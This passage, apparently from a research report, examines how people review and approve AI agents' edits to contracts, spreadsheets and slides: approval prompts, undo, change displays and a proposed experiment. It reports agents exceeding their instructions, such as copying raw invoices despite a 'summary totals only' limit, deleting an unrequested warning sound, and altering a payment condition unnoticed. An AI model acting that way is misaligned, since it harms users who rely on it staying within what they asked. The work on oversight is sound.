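If people skip the check because it takes effort, a designer can try to make skipping harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

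When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with immediate advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. But people in the forcing designs still found the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Participants also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

Tao and colleagues required a third group of students to write a short reason for each decision. These students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions instead of 65%, and they accepted no fewer of the sound ones. However, many of the reasons were as uninformative as "worth adding", and students who didn't simply accept everything took a median of about five minutes to review eight suggestions. At that rate, 40 edits would take 25 minutes.

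In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions meant to make people think critically about an AI's plans for writing tasks. Among the 214 participants, those asked about a plan's hidden assumptions overrelied on the AI less than those asked "what if" questions, but did not differ significantly from those asked no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumption group judged the AI's work less accurately than the group without questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

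Forcing also fits delegated work poorly, because Klein can't first decide how each clause should read without doing the job she gave the agent. Before showing the preview, the agent could ask her which clauses she expects it to change, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Making the check easier looks more promising. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies individual invoices into a file and then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem. The researchers had 80 people decide on such requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts:

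| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

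In the invoice example, the last prompt includes the fact that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, though people also decided faster with that prompt than with the log. Even with the best prompt, people took twice as long as with the ordinary one and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so it is worth using only where a mistake would be serious.

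### The case for reporting afterwards

When an agent makes its changes first and reports them afterwards, the user can judge the actual result, including how the edits work together. In the invoice example, each step looked acceptable, but the combination was a problem. The agent can also keep working without waiting for approval, and the user can review everything in one sitting.

There is some evidence that people pay more attention when software asks rarely and about something substantial. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so the gap isn't due to differences in attention alone.

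If the agent no longer asks, something else has to stop the dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In October 2026, the company announced that this check would replace approval of each action by default in new sessions of most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the change also affects people who don't write code. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Shortening the notice period in a draft contract is none of these, so users still need a report of the edits.

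People can press "Keep all" without reading a report, just as they can approve a prompt without reading it. Propose-and-accept at least leaves the file unchanged until someone clicks to accept.

### Where undo fails

Letting an agent make changes first and report them afterwards depends on undo, and ECHO shows how reliable undo can be within a single file. It saves a copy before every edit and restores that copy on request. The researchers applied large batches of edits to 11 real presentations, reversed them, and compared each file's digital fingerprint with that of the original. All 11 matched exactly. Restoring a saved copy is much safer than using an ordinary undo command, which may leave a file partly changed.

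Even a perfect copy doesn't help in three situations:

- **Later edits depend on the change.** If an agent merges two sheets and Weber builds a forecast on the result, undoing the merge would delete or break the forecast.
- **Other people have seen it.** If the budget shows a wrong price for an hour and Weber quotes that price to a customer by phone, restoring the budget doesn't withdraw the quote.
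- **The change has left the system.** Undo can't reach a sent email, a payment or a file that somebody has downloaded.

All three get more likely with time. An edit that Klein could reverse with one click at noon may take several phone calls to fix by Friday. So software should track whether a change can still be reversed, instead of showing the same "Undo" button all week.

### A rule for choosing

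Other researchers have proposed choosing by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do, then blocks some, allows others and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable, with firmer warnings when it isn't. Damage is hard for software to estimate, but it can usually find out who has access to a file and how many edits there are. This gives a rule in three steps:

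1. If the action or its effects can't be undone, ask immediately before it and show exactly what will happen.
2. If it can be undone, but other people may see or use the result before the user has checked it, prepare the change privately and ask once before releasing it.
3. Otherwise, save a copy, make the change and report it.

A user can decide on up to about ten edits one by one. Beyond that, the software should group similar edits and put the exceptions first. The limit of ten is a judgement, since no study has established where one-by-one review stops working.

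| Task | Can it be undone? | Who may use it before review? | Edits | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the wording of a draft contract that only Klein can open | Yes | Nobody | 10 | Change it at once, with each edit marked and a saved copy |
| Email new payment terms to a customer | No | The customer | 1 | Ask first, with the recipient and full text |
| Convert 400 phone numbers in the customer database | Yes, if the software saves the old ones | Colleagues who call customers | 400 | Preview the groups, apply them after approval, and allow undo by group |
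| Restyle a finished sales presentation that Weber gives tomorrow | Yes, from a saved copy | Weber | Hundreds | Edit a private copy, show the finished pages, and replace the original after approval |

The agent can edit the draft contract without asking, although Klein should still review the edits before the contract goes to the other side. Sending it counts as messaging a customer, so the agent has to ask first.

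Many requests combine several of these cases. In the invented Harbour Dental task, the agent could prepare the contract and budget in private copies, then stop before changing the customer record or sending the confirmation. The prompt for the email should include the earlier change that it passes on:

```
SEND THIS EMAIL? It cannot be undone.
To: Harbour Dental, accounts department

It quotes clause 7, which the agent changed today:
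  Before: "15 days after acceptance and receipt
           of a valid invoice"
  Now:    "30 days after acceptance"

[full text of the email]

[Send]   [Edit]   [Don't send]
```

Klein asked for 30 days, so she will expect that change. With the two versions directly above the button, she has a good chance of noticing that the invoice condition has gone. The prompt "Send confirmation to Harbour Dental?" would also have been accurate, but she would probably have approved it without noticing.

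## What level of detail lets ordinary users spot an unwanted change quickly?

The prompt for the Harbour Dental email shows Marta Klein two short versions of one clause to compare. After a longer task, she could face hundreds of such pairs and would probably stop reading long before the end. A display therefore needs a suitable granularity, which is the size of the unit in which it shows changes, from a single character to the whole task.

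### How to measure whether a display works

Useful measures are the share of unwanted changes that people catch, the share of good changes they wrongly reject, and the time they take. A high catch rate means little by itself, because a user who rejects every edit catches all the bad ones.

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, ten of them unwanted. Klein rejects 40 edits, including eight of the bad ones. Her colleague Jonas Weber rejects ten, including six of the bad ones. She catches more (80% against 60%), but she also rejects 32 of the 90 good edits, or 36%, while he rejects only four, or 4%. Psychologists combine the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells good from bad:

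```
d′ = z(share caught) − z(false alarm rate)
```

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Klein scores 1.2 and Weber 2.0. Pegado and Grainger (2020) used this measure in *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading* to study how well people notice differences between two short series of words. In their earlier research, people found it harder to notice that two neighbouring words had swapped places than that new words had replaced them.

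### What people notice without any marks

People are bad at comparing two versions from memory. The flicker task, a standard test of this, alternates a picture with an altered copy until the viewer finds the difference. One version, described in *Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance*, shows each picture for 600 milliseconds, with a 100-millisecond grey screen in between. According to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, people often need ten seconds or more, even when the change is large.

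The blank screen between the two versions makes the task hard. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* notes that without a gap, changes often "pop out", but people can still miss them if many things change at once. A button that switches instantly between the old and new versions of a slide, in exactly the same position, should therefore work well for spotting one moved logo. It would be much less useful for a budget with 300 recalculated totals.

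Similar experiments exist for text. Bohan and Filik, in *Perspective effects during reading*, had 32 students read short stories twice from the viewpoint of one of two characters. Half the stories changed by one word on the second reading, and the students knew this could happen. In one story, John is good at making cakes, which become either buns or sweets. The students noticed this share of the changes:

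| | Word concerns the reader's character | Word concerns the other character |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning (cakes to buns) | 49% | 34% |
| More distant meaning (cakes to sweets) | 80% | 60% |

Someone who asks an agent to revise the payment clause will probably read the contract with payment in mind, and so be less likely to notice a change in the liability clause. Emphasis within a sentence also seems to matter. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), Sturt, Sanford and colleagues found that readers more often noticed a change such as "cider" to "beer" when the sentence emphasized that word.

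People can even miss changes to their own opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate moral statements, secretly reversed two of the statements, and then asked participants to read some of them aloud and explain their ratings. Participants detected 47% of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just marked. In two similar experiments, participants detected 61% of 161 alterations (*Self-delivered misinformation*) and 40.5% of 264 (*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*). A user who rereads a contract without its changes marked could likewise accept a reversed duty as the one they agreed to.

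### How many errors do careful readers find?

The closest evidence to office work comes from spreadsheet inspection. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people searched spreadsheets for errors. On average, they found 60% of the errors. In a 2004 study it cites, experienced developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than one in ten found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

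How often people catch an error depends on what kind it is. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that proofreaders find 85–95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "live" for "love". *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that inspectors approach 90% only for typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, and do far worse with faulty logic, long formulas and omissions. An agent's mistakes are harder to catch because language models rarely misspell anything. Their mistakes tend to be correctly spelled words, plausible numbers and missing conditions.

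It is unclear how much experience helps people find spreadsheet errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which people found 56% of errors. Experienced spreadsheet users found no more than beginners, but they were faster. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), professionals corrected 25% more formula errors than students had in another experiment. According to the 2008 paper, the 1993 study relied on people's own ratings of their expertise.

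Most of these experiments used planted errors, but natural ones seem about as hard to find. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people who didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained errors found 54 of 97 natural errors. Two auditing programs did so badly that the paper calls them "almost useless". But in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors planted in a spreadsheet, though Copilot found only four. A good model could therefore help choose which edits to show first, as long as the user can still view the rest.

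The inspectors in these experiments had to search whole spreadsheets without a list of changes. A diff leaves much less to search, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how many unwanted changes people would catch with one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people will catch every unwanted change just because it is on the screen.

### Tests with people who review AI's work

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, had ten marketing and sales professionals review eight data analyses by an AI, each explained in plain language. The researchers warned them in every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best. Participants still missed serious flaws that took no technical knowledge to recognise. In one task, five of the ten did not notice that the AI had tested only a price of $1,000 when it had to estimate sales for prices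 between $800 and $1,200.

The researchers then broke the explanations into separate steps, and eight of nine new participants noticed the untested prices. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The groups were tiny, and the separate steps helped substantially only with this fairly obvious flaw. Still, a clear list of steps may help, and extra material beside each step may cancel the benefit. In the first group, nobody noticed that the AI had left out variables it should have added.

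*Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested a writing tool called InkSync on 35 people, mostly office workers, who adapted sales emails with an AI's help. The researchers made about half of the AI's suggestions factually wrong. Without help checking the suggestions, participants kept 23.4% of the wrong ones out of their emails. They kept out 43.5% when the tool marked suggestions containing new information with a warning and had a button that offered web searches to check them. Adding a separate review of the finished email raised the share of errors prevented or detected to 73%.

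This is unusually good evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong and counted how many got through. However, participants seem to have done the unassisted task first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The errors were also false claims about travel destinations, which people can look up, but they couldn't look up whether Klein wanted a three-month notice period.

*Semantic Commit* (2025) compared a tool that presents edits piece by piece with one that applies them automatically. Six participants said the detailed view made conflicts easier to identify and resolve, particularly for local edits. These are opinions, however. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also liked highlighted changes but often accepted them without looking closely.

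### Rasoi: a map of what changed

For large tasks, a display can show which parts of the work changed instead of the individual edits. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for software. After each edit by a coding agent, the tool draws a map of the program's parts and their connections, and marks what has been added, modified or removed since the last map. Users can start with an overview and open any part for more detail. In the study, 12 developers used the tool for a week on their own projects.

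One developer had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The summary beside the map showed a "-1", although the developer had not asked the agent to remove anything. The agent had deleted a short sound that warned users. Another developer saw a highlighted module that "shouldn't have ever been changed".

The map also helped a developer notice missing work, which tracked changes can't show because they record only the edits that were made. The developer had asked for several new modules, saw no new parts on the map, became suspicious and ran the program, which turned out to be broken.

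Ten of the 12 developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, and only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That is healthier than what happened with one PISTA user, who trusted the agent more and checked less. But Sahni and colleagues did not count the unwanted changes that developers missed, or compare the maps with ordinary diffs or written summaries. The coding agent also writes the data for each map, so changes to any part it leaves out won't appear. For an office file, ordinary software, rather than the agent, could list the sheets, slides or records.

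Some of Rasoi's benefits should carry over to office work better than others. Klein only has to know that she didn't ask for a deletion to be alarmed by a "-1". But following the connections between 20 linked worksheets takes the kind of knowledge these developers had of their programs, which many people who use a workbook may lack because they didn't build it.

Programmers' poor results probably apply to office workers more readily than their good results do. Panko reports that people who inspect code alone find only 20–40% of the errors, although *Thinking is Bad* gives 40–60%. Programmers can run tests and ask colleagues to review a change, which is less common with a budget. If programmers miss errors in a clear display, office workers with less support will probably miss them too.

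### Five units compared

Each unit makes some unwanted changes obvious and hides others:

| Unit | Typical entry | Unwanted change it exposes | Unwanted change it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character or word | "30" deleted, "60" inserted | A new deadline in an otherwise untouched clause | A new deadline in a rewritten clause where almost every word has a mark |
| Sentence or cell | The old and new sentence, or the old and new value | A price of €91 instead of €19 | A new formula that gives the same result today |
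| Operation | "Looked up 500 prices in the third column" | The third column contains last year's prices | One price typed by hand among the 500 |
| Object | "Slide 9 removed" | A missing slide, chart or record | A wrong figure in a chart the user asked to change |
| Whole task | "Changed 2 files, sent 1 email" | An email that nobody asked for | A mistake in a file the user expected to change |

*TableTalk* (2025) reports a case in which a spreadsheet agent wrote a formula that displayed "Excellent" if a student's marks added up to 100 and the total otherwise. The values in the column stayed the same, so the participant didn't realise that the formula had changed. A cell-level display should therefore show formulas as well as values. *Visual Checking of Spreadsheets* (2008) reports that people understood spreadsheets better with formulas on paper than with numbers on screen, but found few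 errors with either.

Listing changes by object suits slides, where much of the content isn't text. Fu and colleagues heard from users whose AI edits had broken a diagram or an animation trigger. Comparing only the words on the slide would miss both, while an entry such as "animation on slide 4 removed" would take a second to read.

Operations are a good main unit for showing large edits, but they can be too small or too big. In Sabouri and colleagues' first study, participants found many small steps tedious and steps that combined too much hard to verify. Their finished tool had only a slight advantage in issues detected, so this result doesn't establish how big an operation should be.

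Grouping edits by purpose may save users from worrying about harmless changes without helping them find the harmful ones. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed two changes to a computer game. Half received the changes mixed together and half received them separately. Those who received them separately raised fewer false alarms but found no more of the real defects.

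### When are 500 highlights better than one operation?

A simple cost model shows how checking time and missed errors trade off:

```
total cost = checking time
           + chance of an unwanted change × share missed × loss
```

In the wholesaler's price column, an agent filled in about 500 prices with one lookup formula. Checking all the highlighted prices at two seconds each takes almost 17 minutes, while checking a description of the operation takes 30 seconds.

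Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that the agent typed one price by hand, and that people who look through the highlights catch it 60% of the time. The description of the operation doesn't mention it, so everyone who reads only that misses it. A third display adds a list of exceptions, which takes another ten seconds to read and lets people catch the typed price 90% of the time. The loss is the time it takes to deal with the consequences of a missed error:

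| Display | Checking time | Share missed | Total cost if the loss is 2 hours | Total cost if the loss is 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 highlighted cells | 1,000 s | 40% | 1,144 s | 2,440 s |
| One operation | 30 s | 100% | 390 s | 3,630 s |
| One operation and its exceptions | 40 s | 10% | 76 s | 400 s |

With a two-hour loss, the operation alone costs about a third as much as the highlights. With a 20-hour loss, the highlights are cheaper. The ranking reverses where the extra checking time equals the loss it prevents:

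```
970 s = 1/20 × 60% × loss
loss  = 32,333 s, or about 9 hours
```

The 60% is a high estimate for a two-second glance at each cell. If people caught only 20% of the typed prices, the ranking would not reverse until the loss reached about 27 hours. InkSync's users took an average of 44 seconds to check a suggestion, and at that speed 500 cells would take more than six hours. If a user wrongly suspects 1% of the good cells and spends a minute on each, these false alarms add five minutes to the time needed to review the highlights.

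The best level of detail also depends on the kind of error. If the agent took all the prices from last year's column, a description of the operation is best however serious a missed mistake would be, because it is both quicker to check and more likely to reveal the mistake.

Laban and colleagues describe the errors in their tests as "sparse but severe". With such errors, people are most tempted to choose the quick display just when the errors it hides do the most harm. Adding the exceptions to that display removes most of this problem, provided the software can identify them. When it can't, as with 500 corrected spellings of customer names, the user may have to read the full list or accept the risk of missing an error.

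### Displays in layers

No single unit is enough, so the display should combine them. It can open with the scope of the task and anything unusual, and keep the operations and individual edits one click away. Suppose Weber asks an agent to put a sales presentation into the company's new colours:

```
"Put the sales presentation into the new colours."

SCOPE      1 file, 24 slides. No other files changed.

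REMOVED    Speaker notes on slide 9          [Show] [Restore]

UNUSUAL    Slide 14: the chart is now a picture
           and will no longer update         [Show] [Undo]

AS ASKED   312 colours changed on 24 slides  [Show] [Undo]
```

The top layer shows that the whole task involved two changes to objects and one operation. Selecting "Show" beside the colours would open a list of slides, and selecting a slide would open a list of its elements with their old and new colours. The word "Removed" signals an unwanted change, as "-1" does in Rasoi's case, because Weber didn't ask the agent to delete anything.

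One objection is that few users will open the lower layers, and some evidence supports it. InkSync's users started an average of 2.1 checks for every 6.2 suggestions, although half of the suggestions were wrong, and fewer than half of PISTA's participants used its formula view. However, Miller and Marshall's early testers opened every group of replacements, so people do look if they don't trust the grouping.

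The objection is much weaker if the top layer already contains the unwanted change. Suppose a short summary reveals 20% of unwanted changes, a third of users open the details when it doesn't, and those who do catch 60% of what is there:

```
share caught = 20% + 80% × 1/3 × 60% = 36%
```

If twice as many users opened the details, the share of unwanted changes they see would rise to 52%. If the top layer showed 80% of unwanted changes and no more users opened the details, the share would rise to 84%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that designers should put more effort into choosing what goes at the top than into persuading people to open the details.

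Eight of the 12 developers found Rasoi most useful at specific moments, mainly after a large change, rather than throughout their work. Weber would likewise probably want the summary when the presentation is finished, rather than a running account of 312 colours.

### Marks that everyone can read

Many displays rely on colour, but people with the common forms of colour blindness can confuse red with green, and the difference also disappears on a black-and-white printout. InkSync's review screen, for example, highlights verified text in green and incorrect text in red. Words or symbols beside the colour solve this problem. Rasoi also colours the changed parts, but a number alerted the developer to the missing sound.

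Screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users, may not announce a cell's colour or a line through a word. If "30" is struck out and "60" inserted after it, the user could hear "30 60 days". An entry such as "Payment term: was 30 days, now 60 days" avoids the problem. A blind user also has to listen to the entries one after another instead of glancing over 500 highlights, so it is especially important to put exceptions first and add headings the user can jump between.

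Showing the old and new text together also relies less on users' memory. In a second experiment, Bohan and Filik found that readers with lower working memory noticed 87–88% of changes relevant to their assigned viewpoint but only 52–58% of other changes. That group had 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But users who struggle to remember the old version will probably benefit most from seeing it beside the new one.

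### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have planted unwanted changes in an agent's office work and measured how many of them ordinary users catch with different displays. Such a test would not be hard to design. Office workers would first get to know a contract, a budget, a presentation and a mailbox the way they know their own files. They would then read an instruction and review what an agent did in response.

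The requested work would always be correct. Some files would also contain one planted change, such as a different amount, a deleted condition, an exception in a bulk edit, a newly visible sheet or an edit to a file outside the request. The rest would contain none, so researchers could count false alarms. Participants would use five displays in turn: marked words and cells, operations, objects, a model-written summary, and layers. Each file would appear equally often with each display. The researchers would record what participants reported, how long they took and which details they opened.

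The experiment should include a version in which only one file in 20 has a planted change. Half of Bohan and Filik's texts contained a change and half of InkSync's suggestions were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A real agent may make 50 correct edits before a bad one, and by then its user may have stopped checking.

That version requires many reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a display that reveals 60% of unwanted changes and one that reveals 75%, researchers need about 150 planted changes per display. If one file in 20 contains a planted change, that means 3,000 files per display. If each review takes a minute, the five displays together require 250 hours of participants' time. A company that sells an office agent could fund that, but it is too much for most of the small academic studies done so far.
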